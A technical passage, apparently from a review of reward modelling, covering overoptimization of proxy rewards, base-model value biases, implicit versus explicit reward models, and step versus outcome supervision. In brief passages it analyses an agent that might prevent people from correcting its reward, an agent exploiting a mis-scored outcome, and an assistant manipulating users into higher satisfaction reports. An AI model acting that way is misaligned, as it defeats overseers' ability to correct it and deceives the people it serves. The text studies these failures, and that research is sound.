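- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent of one another and of which outcomes are attainable.

Independence between outcomes is the least realistic of these assumptions, because it means that learning about one disaster gives no information about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues partly relax it by letting all outcomes in a known group share a reward. They argue that this would hardly help, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, and a group may be no easier to attain than a single outcome. But rewards are still independent across groups. If the true reward were instead a weighted sum of known features, a few weights would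 determine the value of every outcome.

Aouad and colleagues use a similar model but get a much milder result because they make a different assumption about unfamiliar choices. They assume that a response nobody has compared is worth as much on average as the reference policy's usual response, so excessive optimization wastes effort but does no damage. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that selects among a decent model's responses, but the pessimism of Marklund and colleagues is more plausible for an agent that can reach states no existing policy reaches.

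Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can be useful. Under a mild condition, some proxy combined with a strong enough KL penalty does better than any uninformed policy, however few bits the designers can provide. This matches the early, rising part of the gold-reward curves.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly apply to a language model that developers train for a limited time and then deploy unchanged. Such a model is a policy, like the CoinRun agent, and needn't be maximizing anything when people use it. They leave open when such models are safe.

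### Fresh feedback and its limits

Developers can collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. In the table above, the policy trained on Candidate 2 with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2 chooses C about three-quarters of the time. A new sample from that policy would be mostly C, and a score of 2 for C would no longer fit the data once it included comparisons involving C.

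Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari result in which a new agent was trained on a reward model that was no longer updated. During training, the reward model's scores rose while the real game score plummeted.

Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of fresh feedback. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same, the final gold reward is

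k · (d/k) · [a − b·log(d/k)] = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The k rounds therefore add b·d·log k, so going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen. The benefit comes entirely from the term in b, the constant that Gao and colleagues link to unfamiliar responses. Fresh feedback does not recover the part of a that is lost to noise. The estimate assumes that distances add across rounds, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

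Marklund and colleagues likewise suggest updating the proxy while the agent acts, partly by letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, and they leave open whether such updates would prevent catastrophe.

The main objection is that feedback comes only after the behaviour. This is usually fine for a chatbot in training, because developers can discard a bad response. But an agent that plans can use a model of its environment to find a plan it has never tried, and carrying it out once may be enough to cause a disaster. If an agent trained on Candidate 1, which gives D too high a score, works out how to reach D, it will go there at the first opportunity and incur the true reward of −10 before anyone can correct that score.

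A capable agent might also foresee that people will correct its reward. Its behaviour after the correction would score worse under the current reward, so the agent would have a reason to prevent the correction.

The designers therefore have to keep the agent from ever going to D. Pessimism about unfamiliar options would do this, but only if the agent can't fool whatever detects them. Leike and colleagues propose asking people about behaviour that the agent hasn't carried out. This would expose Candidate 1's mistake only if someone thought to ask about D and the description made clear what was wrong with it.

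## Reward models trained on the same comparisons

In the four-option example, D never appeared in the comparisons, so something other than the data had to determine its score. For a neural reward model, that could be the network it starts from or the way it calculates a score. Developers usually start from an existing language model, called the *base model*, which has already learned from a vast amount of text. They then train it on pairs of responses to minimize the average of

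−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / [1 + exp(−z)]

Here σ converts the difference between two scores into the predicted probability of the choice people made. Researchers have tested the influence of the base model and of the calculation by changing one at a time while keeping the comparisons fixed.

### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for models built on Meta's Llama 3. Because each model scored every token, no one-token answer can score higher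 than the best one found for that model.

The same developer trained two of the ten models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", while the one built on Llama scored three spellings of "freedom" above "LOVE". The Gemma model's lowest scores went mostly to violent words and slurs, while the Llama model's went mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers think this happens because these words often appear in the rejected responses in safety data, and the low scores then carry over to a harmless question.

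One prompt and two models are weak evidence, so Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten models on 54 versions of the prompt, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. They sorted the answers with a psychology dictionary that lists words about individual goals, such as "success" (*agency*), and words about relationships, such as "friends" (*communion*). When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

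These ten models also differed in size, developer and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base model. In the 2025 data, the base model alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how similarly two models ranked tokens. But in a regression that also included how close the two models were on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models, that closeness had a coefficient of 0.69, while sharing a base model had a coefficient of only 0.05.

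### The same difference in the base models

The split between agency and communion exists before any reward training. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to words as answers, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

In direct preference optimization, the reward is the logarithm of the ratio between a model's new and old probabilities, up to scale and a constant. The same calculation works for two models when neither was trained from the other, so it can give the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it q, the implied score is log q − log p.

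The raw ratio is extreme for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average probability:

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

For example, a token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹ has a log ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of only about 3 × 10⁻⁹. On the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score and "Love" had the second lowest, after a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

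### Training on identical data

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and data for both. They trained on Skywork, which had about 77,000 comparisons, and on subsets of Unified Feedback with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on each saved copy.

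With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the first saved copy, narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, and then stayed roughly constant. The models had moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and lowered "accuracy".

More data narrowed the gap further, and roughly 100,000 comparisons closed most of it. The source of the data mattered little. However, the 100,000 figure comes from one pair of base models and two dimensions of value, and it is close to the largest amount of data tested.

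A third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, didn't follow the pattern. Its reward model favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and this preference didn't weaken during training on Skywork. After training on more than 100,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, its reward model still differed from the other two.

A large gap also remained between two models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team had added a term to the loss to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases. The "LOVE" and "freedom" models, the most striking example, belong to this family, so the difference between them may be partly due to this unusual training method. Testing that would require a matching pair trained without the extra term, which Christian and colleagues didn't train.

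The base model also affects how well a reward model judges answers that are plainly right or wrong. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several base models on two data sets. In mathematics, models built on Qwen 2.5 7B outperformed even those built on Llama 3.1 70B, and the choice of data had no clear effect. The data mattered more in other areas. For example, the Skywork data helped with safety, and the other data set helped with factual accuracy.

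### How closely the models agreed on familiar responses

Christian and colleagues show that reward models trained on the same comparisons extrapolate differently when they start from different base models. They don't report how accurately the models rank the training pairs, so their study doesn't show that two rewards can match on the training data and diverge elsewhere. Some of the gap between the models could come from an imperfect fit to the comparisons, but the gap stopped shrinking well before training ended, so more steps on the same data probably wouldn't have removed it.

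Two reward models with similar benchmark scores can still disagree on many questions. On RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the one correct response out of four in most categories, Skywork's model built on Gemma 2 27B scores 75.8% and its model built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 73.1%. The two models could disagree on about half the questions if their mistakes never overlapped.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the language model T5 five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each pretrained model on the same human annotations, again varying only the seed. At the largest of three sizes, the 25 reward models had an average accuracy of 71.4% on unseen comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. On unseen comparisons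 of chatbot replies, the average was 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The models diverged when the researchers used them to select responses. Given 16 candidates, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time. A reward model's top-scoring responses also got lower scores from models with a different pretraining run than from models with the same one. During reinforcement learning, the rankings of different models agreed less and less, especially when the KL penalty was weak. At 71% accuracy, the models can also disagree on many familiar pairs, so they aren't exactly equivalent, but the results show that nearly equal accuracy guarantees little about which responses an optimizer selects.

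Reward models can score responses differently even when they share a pretraining run. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained identically on the same data from the same starting network. The variance of their scores for a given response averaged more than 4. Some of that variance could be harmless, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect the comparisons. But the gap between the preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially between models.

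Random seeds therefore produce some divergence on their own. Unlike that divergence, the base-model effect has a consistent direction, since the Llama and Gemma families differ in the same way across versions and sizes.

Disagreement among reward models can indicate that a response is unlike their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models, for instance by taking their average score minus the standard deviation, and found that this reduced overoptimization. The method worked better when the five models came from different pretraining runs, but it could not correct mistakes that all five shared. For example, policies trained to write factually consistent summaries made them too short, and all five reward models gave these summaries high scores.

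Such shared errors may come from the comparisons. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models' scores correlate with how typical a response is of particular language models, and suggests that the reward models learned those styles from preference data containing many responses by Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Preference data can't explain why Christian and colleagues' own Llama and Gemma reward models differ, because both learned from the same data.

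The choice of base model can also affect the policy. Malik and colleagues trained one language model by reinforcement learning with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with decent benchmark scores generally gave good results, but performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy, even if its benchmark score was among the highest. When they instead used reward models to select the best of 16 responses, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results across 113 reward models, possibly because best-of-16 stays within about 1.8 nats of the original policy, while reinforcement learning can move much further.

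### Two ways to read a score from one network

The other comparison keeps the base model fixed as well. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model that differ only in how they calculate the score.

An *explicit reward model* reads its score from the network's hidden representation of the complete response, which is a list of numbers h(x, y) for a prompt x and response y. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

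r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩

An *implicit reward model* uses the reward from direct preference optimization, c · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the logarithm turns the reward into a sum over tokens:

r(x, y) = c · Σ log[π(y_k | x, y_<k) / π_ref(y_k | x, y_<k)]

Both kinds can start from the same language model and minimize the same loss on the same pairs.

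### Why the implicit reward follows the wording

Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers, and training teaches an implicit reward model that "yes" is better than "no". It does this by raising the logit of "yes" by 2 and lowering that of "no" by 2. With c = 1, the result is:

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | 40% | 92.1% | 0.83 |
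| certainly | 10% | 3.1% | **−1.17** |
| no (rejected) | 40% | 1.7% | −3.17 |
| nope | 10% | 3.1% | **−1.17** |

"Certainly" means the same as "yes" here, but its reward falls because probabilities must sum to one and "yes" now has most of the total. It ends up with the same reward as "nope". Razin and colleagues prove a general result for one-token responses when training leaves the hidden representations unchanged. In that case, an implicit reward model's accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses stays at 50%, however long training lasts.

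An explicit reward model can do better. After one small training step on a pair, its score for a new response changes by

η · g · ⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩

where η is the step size and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The words matter only through the representations. If a single number represents agreement, with "yes" at 1, "certainly" at 0.8, "no" at −1 and "nope" at −0.8, the step raises the score of "certainly" by 1.6ηg and lowers that of "nope" by the same amount. This depends on the base model having already placed "certainly" near "yes".

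For longer responses, the change in the implicit reward compares every token of the new response with every token of the training responses. Each comparison multiplies the similarity of the two tokens' contexts by a coefficient ρ. The terms for the chosen response count positively and those for the rejected response negatively. For a new token a in context A and a training token b in context B,

ρ = 1[a = b] − π(a | B) − π(b | A) + Σ_v π(v | A) · π(v | B)

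The first term of ρ is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose "yes" and "certainly" each have a probability of 50% in both contexts. If the tokens match, ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. If they differ, it is −0.5. So when a chosen response contains "yes", training pushes "certainly" down as much as it pushes "yes" up. Pushing down "no" in a rejected response can also push up "nope". An implicit reward model can therefore score a paraphrase of the rejected response above a paraphrase of the chosen one, which can make it less accurate than random guessing on paraphrases.

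This analysis again assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed. In the experiments, Razin and colleagues trained the whole network.

### Recognizing solutions without producing them

Other researchers had suggested a different reason why implicit reward models are weak. Raising a response's implicit reward tends to make the language model more likely to produce that response, so perhaps the model has to learn to generate good answers, which is often harder than recognizing them.

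Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained both kinds of reward model from the language model Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. They then tested the models on 200 more networks.

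| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in training | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy in test | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct routes generated | – | 0 |

The implicit model recognized valid routes at least as well as the explicit one, but it produced none when given one attempt at each network. An implicit reward model therefore does not need to learn to generate solutions to recognize them.

They also prove that an implicit reward model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most exp(δ/c). With c = 1 and δ = 5, a model that found a solution once in a billion attempts would then find one at most about once in 6.7 million. But the experiment used c = 0.01, which makes the factor e¹⁰⁰ even for a margin of 1, so the bound barely constrains the trained models and the failed attempts are better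 evidence.

### Perfect on the original answers, backwards on paraphrases

To test the effect of wording directly, Razin and colleagues took statements that a language model can agree or disagree with. They wrote four responses that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". The chosen response was always one that agreed. They used four language models to train both kinds of reward model on 80 statements, then tested the reward models on those statements and 40 new ones, with both the original responses and paraphrases.

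| Responses | Statements | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1 | **0.022** |
| Paraphrased | New | 1 | **0.019** |

Both kinds of model ranked every training pair correctly, though the size of the reward gap within a pair may have differed between models. Off the training distribution, their rankings were almost entirely opposite.

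The choice of phrases may have exaggerated the result. The paraphrases that agree begin "My response would be", and two of the four rejected responses in training also begin with "My". Under the formula for ρ, lowering the probability of "My" as an opening word would count against these paraphrases even before the word that expresses agreement. The wording still caused the failure, but other paraphrases might have produced accuracies further from zero.

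### A reversal when the subject changes

Razin and colleagues then used more realistic data and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 comparisons of chatbot answers and another on 1,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions. Both kinds of reward model ranked more than 99.3% of their training pairs correctly on average, so they can have disagreed on the order of at most about 1.4% of them. The test accuracies were:

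| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples of the same kind | **0.752** | 0.646 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | **0.665** | 0.602 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | **0.720** |
| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | **0.988** | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

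The chat models agreed on the training sample but not on the training distribution, since their accuracies differed by about 10 points on new examples of the same kind. The mathematics models came closer to agreeing on the distribution. The explicit and implicit models were both about 97% accurate on new examples, so they ranked at most about 6% of those pairs differently. On mathematics from another source, which Razin and colleagues treat as a change of wording, the explicit models stayed near perfect and the implicit ones fell almost to chance.

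The explicit models lost their advantage when tested on a subject they weren't trained on. After training on chat, they averaged 0.513 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.754 on code, while the implicit models averaged 0.737 and 0.830. The two kinds were level on a second set of mathematics problems. After training on mathematics, the implicit models were again better on code (0.740 against 0.604), but both kinds scored below 0.5 on chat.

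Razin and colleagues don't explain this reversal, and it may not hold for every change of subject. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones when both were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles.

Generalizing by meaning can also spread harmful preferences. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes training on 1,000 pairs of responses from advice areas such as medicine and finance. A preference for harmful advice carried over to general questions, but a benign preference trained the same way did not.

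### Why a sum over tokens is not a judgement of each step

An implicit reward gives each token a number that measures how much more probable the token has become in its context, whether or not the reasoning at that point is sound. These numbers can look like scores for the steps of an answer, but nobody has judged individual tokens. The loss contains only the total for each complete response, which doesn't determine how much each token contributes. How the total is divided among tokens depends on how training happens to change the network's next-token probabilities. A person who labels the steps of a solution supplies information that comparisons of whole responses don't contain.

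Both kinds of reward model can score a partial response. An explicit one can apply its weights to the representation at the end of each step, and an implicit one can add up the terms within a step. Razin and colleagues mention both methods but study rewards for complete responses, so their findings are only indirect evidence about whether rewarding steps generalizes better than rewarding results.

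One of their additional experiments separates the use of many positions from the use of token probabilities. They trained explicit reward models on the representations of all the tokens in a response instead of only the last, and these models still generalized better than the implicit ones. Using every position was therefore not enough to cause the implicit models' weakness.

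## Step labels and outcome labels for multi-step reasoning

Suppose a language model solves a problem in two steps, and the training data contain two solutions. One takes step a1 and then b1, reaches the right answer and gets a total of 1. The other takes a2 and then b2, reaches a wrong answer and gets 0. Two scorers that give each step a number and add the numbers up can both fit these totals:

| Solution | In training | Scorer 1 (credits a1) | Scorer 2 (credits b1) |
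|---|---|---|---|
| a1, b1 | yes | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| a2, b2 | yes | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| a1, b2 | no | **1** | **0** |
| a2, b1 | no | **0** | **1** |

The scorers agree exactly on the training distribution but rank the two new solutions in opposite orders. A person can distinguish the scorers by labeling individual steps, for the same reason that comparisons of fragments determine more than comparisons of whole trajectories. If the person labels a1 as 1 and b1 as 0, Scorer 2 no longer fits the data. But these labels give no information about a new step, a3. As with option D, the score of a3 depends on which familiar steps the scorer's network treats as similar to it.

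A *process reward model* learns from labels for individual steps, and an *outcome reward model* learns from labels for final results. Most of the experiments below use these models to choose among solutions or candidate steps, which is simpler than training an agent on approval of each action.

### Early experiments in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of step labels and outcome labels, using grade-school word problems and a 70-billion-parameter language model. They trained the outcome reward model on 96 sampled solutions per problem, each labelled by whether its final answer was right. For the process reward model, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. Because this was so little data, they started training the process reward model from the finished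 outcome reward model, so the two were not independent.

They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step:

| How the model trained | How they chose the answer | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | **19.8%** |
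| On human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| On human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| On its own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | **12.4%** |
| On its own solutions that the outcome reward model rated highest | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Training on final answers alone produced correct answers about as often as training on human-written solutions, but more of those correct answers came from wrong reasoning. One solution to a problem about face masks included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total.

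The outcome reward model's predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because a network can more easily recognize a sound step than work out the answer. They warn that this agreement with the step labels may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting more satisfaction.

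The reasoning error rates are rough estimates. For the two reward models in the middle rows, they ranged from 0.6–8.3% and 0.5–6.5%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to find a mistake, so the difference between 4.4% and 3.5% means little. Uesato and colleagues also tested their models on pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder dataset. All of the models got 60–70% wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of supervision.

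In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built their reward models from GPT-4 and used far more step labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and scored a solution by multiplying these probabilities. Each reward model then selected one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The process reward model selected a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, and the outcome reward model did so for 72.4%.

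They then took 234 questions from exams published after the collection of the models' pretraining data. Each method chose among 100 solutions:

| Exam | Questions | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
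| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

On the three AP exams, which American high-school students take for university credit, the outcome reward model did worse than majority voting, which picks the most common answer. It did much better than majority voting on the AMC questions, which come from a mathematics competition. The process reward model beat majority voting on every exam.

The process reward model's lead over the outcome reward model grew from 5.8 points on MATH to 9.1 on the exams, but with only 234 exam questions, the increase could easily be chance. The two models' training data also differed. The outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, whereas the step labels came mostly from wrong solutions that an earlier process reward model had scored highly. The lead therefore survived a modest distribution shift, but because the training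 data differed, the results don't establish that step labels caused it.

### Transfer in tool use and search

For *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) wrote 485 questions that require a chain of calls to tools such as a search engine and a calculator. They trained a process reward model and an outcome reward model on synthetic questions, with GPT-4o as the labeller, and tested both on the 485 human-checked questions. For each question, each reward model chose one of 30 attempts by Llama 3.1 8B. The process reward model chose an attempt with the right answer 42.65% of the time, and the outcome reward model did so 23.89% of the time. On attempts by a fine-tuned version of Llama, the process reward model reached 60.25%, about 11 points ahead of the outcome reward model.

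This lead depends heavily on how the step scores are combined. The 60.25% comes from scoring each attempt by its highest-scoring step. Scoring by the average step gives 25.74%, by the worst step 23.68%, and by the product of the scores, the rule Lightman and colleagues used, 23.06%. All three are far below the outcome reward model's result of about 49%. Nath and colleagues explain that using the worst step or the average penalizes attempts that recover from a mistake, while using the product favours short attempts. The highest-scoring step tends to come late in an attempt, when its score better predicts success, so scoring by that step makes the process reward model behave more like an outcome reward model.

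Labeling the thought, the choice of tool and the tool's input separately did not help either, and accuracy fell from 60.25% to 49.48%. Nath and colleagues compared these variants on the benchmark itself and reported the best one, so their result probably exaggerates the process reward model's lead.

In *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared sources of labels for agents that search Wikipedia. At each step, a reward model chose among the agent's candidate queries and answers. The reward models learned from 1,000 questions in one collection, HotpotQA. On another collection, 2WikiMultihopQA, the agents' answers got these scores for word overlap with the correct answer:

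| Labels for the reward model | Score |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | 55.6 |
| Steps, labelled by rollouts | **49.6** |
| Steps, labelled by GPT-4o | 57.9 |

A *rollout* continues from a given step to the end, and the step gets credit if the final answer is right. This works badly for search because the agent can run a useless query and then answer correctly from memory, which gives the query credit. Xiong and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the queries directly, by whether they were precise, new and still needed. On medical questions, its ratings agreed with those of human experts 85.8% of the time. The labels still used some outcome information, because the researchers kept only search paths that ended in a right answer.

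They also report that their full system generalizes better than search agents trained only on final answers. That system uses a different agent design and a reward model at every step, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that process reward models can also be overoptimized. Xiong and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when accuracy on medical questions fell from 72.8% with 15 candidates per step to 71.2% with 20. The drop is about 20 questions out of 1,273, so it could be due to chance.

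### How outcome training can change step judgements

Fan, Cong and colleagues (September 2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to judge steps without step labels. The model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step as valid or not, and predicts whether the final answer is right. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The step marks don't affect the reward, but checking the steps carefully makes the prediction more likely to be correct.

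They tested the models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step or to recognize that there is none. All the rows below start from the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the problems get harder from left to right:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | OmniMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 68.7 | 63.6 | 58.1 |
| Step labels from rollouts, no written reasoning | 81.3 | 68.7 | **52.0** | **45.0** |
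| 197,000 outcome labels, implicit reward | 56.8 | 44.8 | 30.3 | 34.0 |
| 3,200 outcome labels, written reasoning | 84.6 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 69.0 |

The model trained on step labels was much better than the untrained one on school problems but worse on olympiad problems. Fan and colleagues' model, which was trained on outcome labels, improved on all four sets. This doesn't show that outcome labels transfer better, because the model trained on step labels doesn't write out its reasoning and the other two do. When Fan and colleagues removed the written reasoning, outcome training raised the average score by only 0.7 points instead of 13.9. A fair comparison would need a model that writes out its reasoning and is trained on step labels for the same solutions. The untrained model already averaged 63.8, so the outcome labels strengthened an ability it had before this training.

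The result depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly improved at predicting outcomes, but its step judgements peaked early in training and then got worse. A counterpart trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning improved at both and then levelled off. Fan and colleagues suggest that the weaker model learned a shortcut, recognising that a solution was wrong without locating the error. They recommend stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the written reasoning starts to get shorter. This stopping rule requires no step labels.

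Their theory helps explain why this can happen. They prove that the written reasoning must contain at least

H(D | R) − H(error) − H(D | Y, R)

bits of information about the correct step labels Y. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D after the model has read the solution but before it has reasoned about it. H(error) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads as often as the final prediction is wrong. H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains even if one knows the step labels. For example, if the outcome starts as an even bet (1 bit), the prediction is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits) and 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits about the steps.

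Since the outcome is either right or wrong, this minimum is at most 1 bit. Locating the first mistake in a ten-step solution can take up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, because the mistake could be in any of the ten steps or there could be none. A model could therefore satisfy the bound by detecting that a solution contains a mistake without locating it, which is the shortcut that Fan and colleagues suspect.

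The last term may also explain why the method helped less with agents that use tools. These agents often fail by leaving out a necessary action, and labels on the actions they did take don't reveal the omission. On a benchmark of agent steps, three models improved by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, but one of them got 3.2 points worse on HotpotQA.

A model that gets better at judging steps doesn't necessarily get better at choosing solutions. Training raised the ProcessBench average of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version built for longer reasoning, from 60.3 to 85.2. But its accuracy at picking the best of eight solutions rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%, and even a perfect judge would have reached only 78.1%.

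### When totals are enough to learn from

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcome data are not fundamentally harder to learn from than step data. They compare a data set that records the reward of every step with one that records only the total. From the totals, they fit the step rewards whose sums come closest to the recorded values. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rewards misjudge the return of any policy π by at most a constant times

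H^(3/2) · √(C · log(N/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded trajectories, and N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C is Jiang and Xie's coverage ratio, which here compares how often π and the policy that produced the data take each action in each state.

This is surprising because errors on individual steps can cancel in every training total and still add up in a new trajectory, as they do in the two-solution example. Requiring good coverage of whole trajectories would rule this out, but is usually impractical. Suppose a task has 20 steps, with one state and two actions at each, and the data policy chooses uniformly at random. A policy that always takes the same action takes it only twice as often as the data policy does, so C = 2, but it produces the resulting trajectory 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often.

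Jia and colleagues avoid this cost with their *change of trajectory measure lemma*. If f is the total error along a trajectory, then up to a constant and logarithmic factors,

average of f² under π ≤ H³ · C · average of f² in the data

In the 20-step task, the multiplier is 8,000 × 2 = 16,000 instead of a million, and the gap widens rapidly as tasks get longer.

The proof relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Suppose a1 and a2 lead to the same state, and the data policy sometimes chooses b1 there and sometimes b2. Its choice doesn't depend on the earlier step, so it sometimes follows a1 with b2. The total for that solution shows which scorer is wrong.

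More generally, the errors before and after a given state s are independent, so their variances add up:

Var(total error | s) = Var(error before s) + Var(error after s)

If the total error is nearly always close to zero, both variances must be small. The error before s is then always close to some number c(s), and the error after s is close to −c(s), so the error on a step from s to s′ is close to c(s′) − c(s). This is potential shaping, which cancels along any trajectory, including new ones. The argument can fail in states that the data policy rarely visits, but π visits those states at most C times as often as the data policy does.

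The two-solution data can't satisfy these assumptions with a useful value of C. If both first steps lead to the same state, a Markov policy that uses both b1 and b2 would eventually mix the pairs. If they lead to different states, b1 never follows a2 in the data, and C is infinite for any policy that chooses b1 after a2.

Language models are normally in the latter situation, because the state is the whole text so far. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that even a small change of wording creates a new state, so a reward model has to extrapolate. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering single actions in this setting is essentially the same as covering whole trajectories. Outcome data may still be about as good as step data, but the theorem guarantees little for either. A reward model can generalize usefully to new text only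 with assumptions about the reward, such as that it belongs to a short list of candidates that treat similar steps alike.

### Why advantages can serve as step rewards and Q-values can mislead

When an agent can be restarted from any step, developers can turn outcomes into step rewards by running rollouts from each step. The average result estimates the step's *Q-value*, the expected return from taking that step and then following some policy μ. The *advantage* is the Q-value minus V, the expected return from following μ from the state before the step. Jia and colleagues prove that an agent can safely maximize the sum of advantages but not the sum of Q-values.

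Their example has two steps. The agent first goes to room X or room Y, which gives no reward. Room X offers rewards of 1 and 0, and room Y offers 2/3 and 1/2. The policy μ goes to X and would take the worse option in either room. The table shows what an agent gets by taking the better option in each room:

| Quantity summed over the two steps | Through X | Through Y |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 + 1 = **1** | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 |
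| Q-value | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 2/3 = **7/6** |
| Advantage | 0 + 1 = **1** | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

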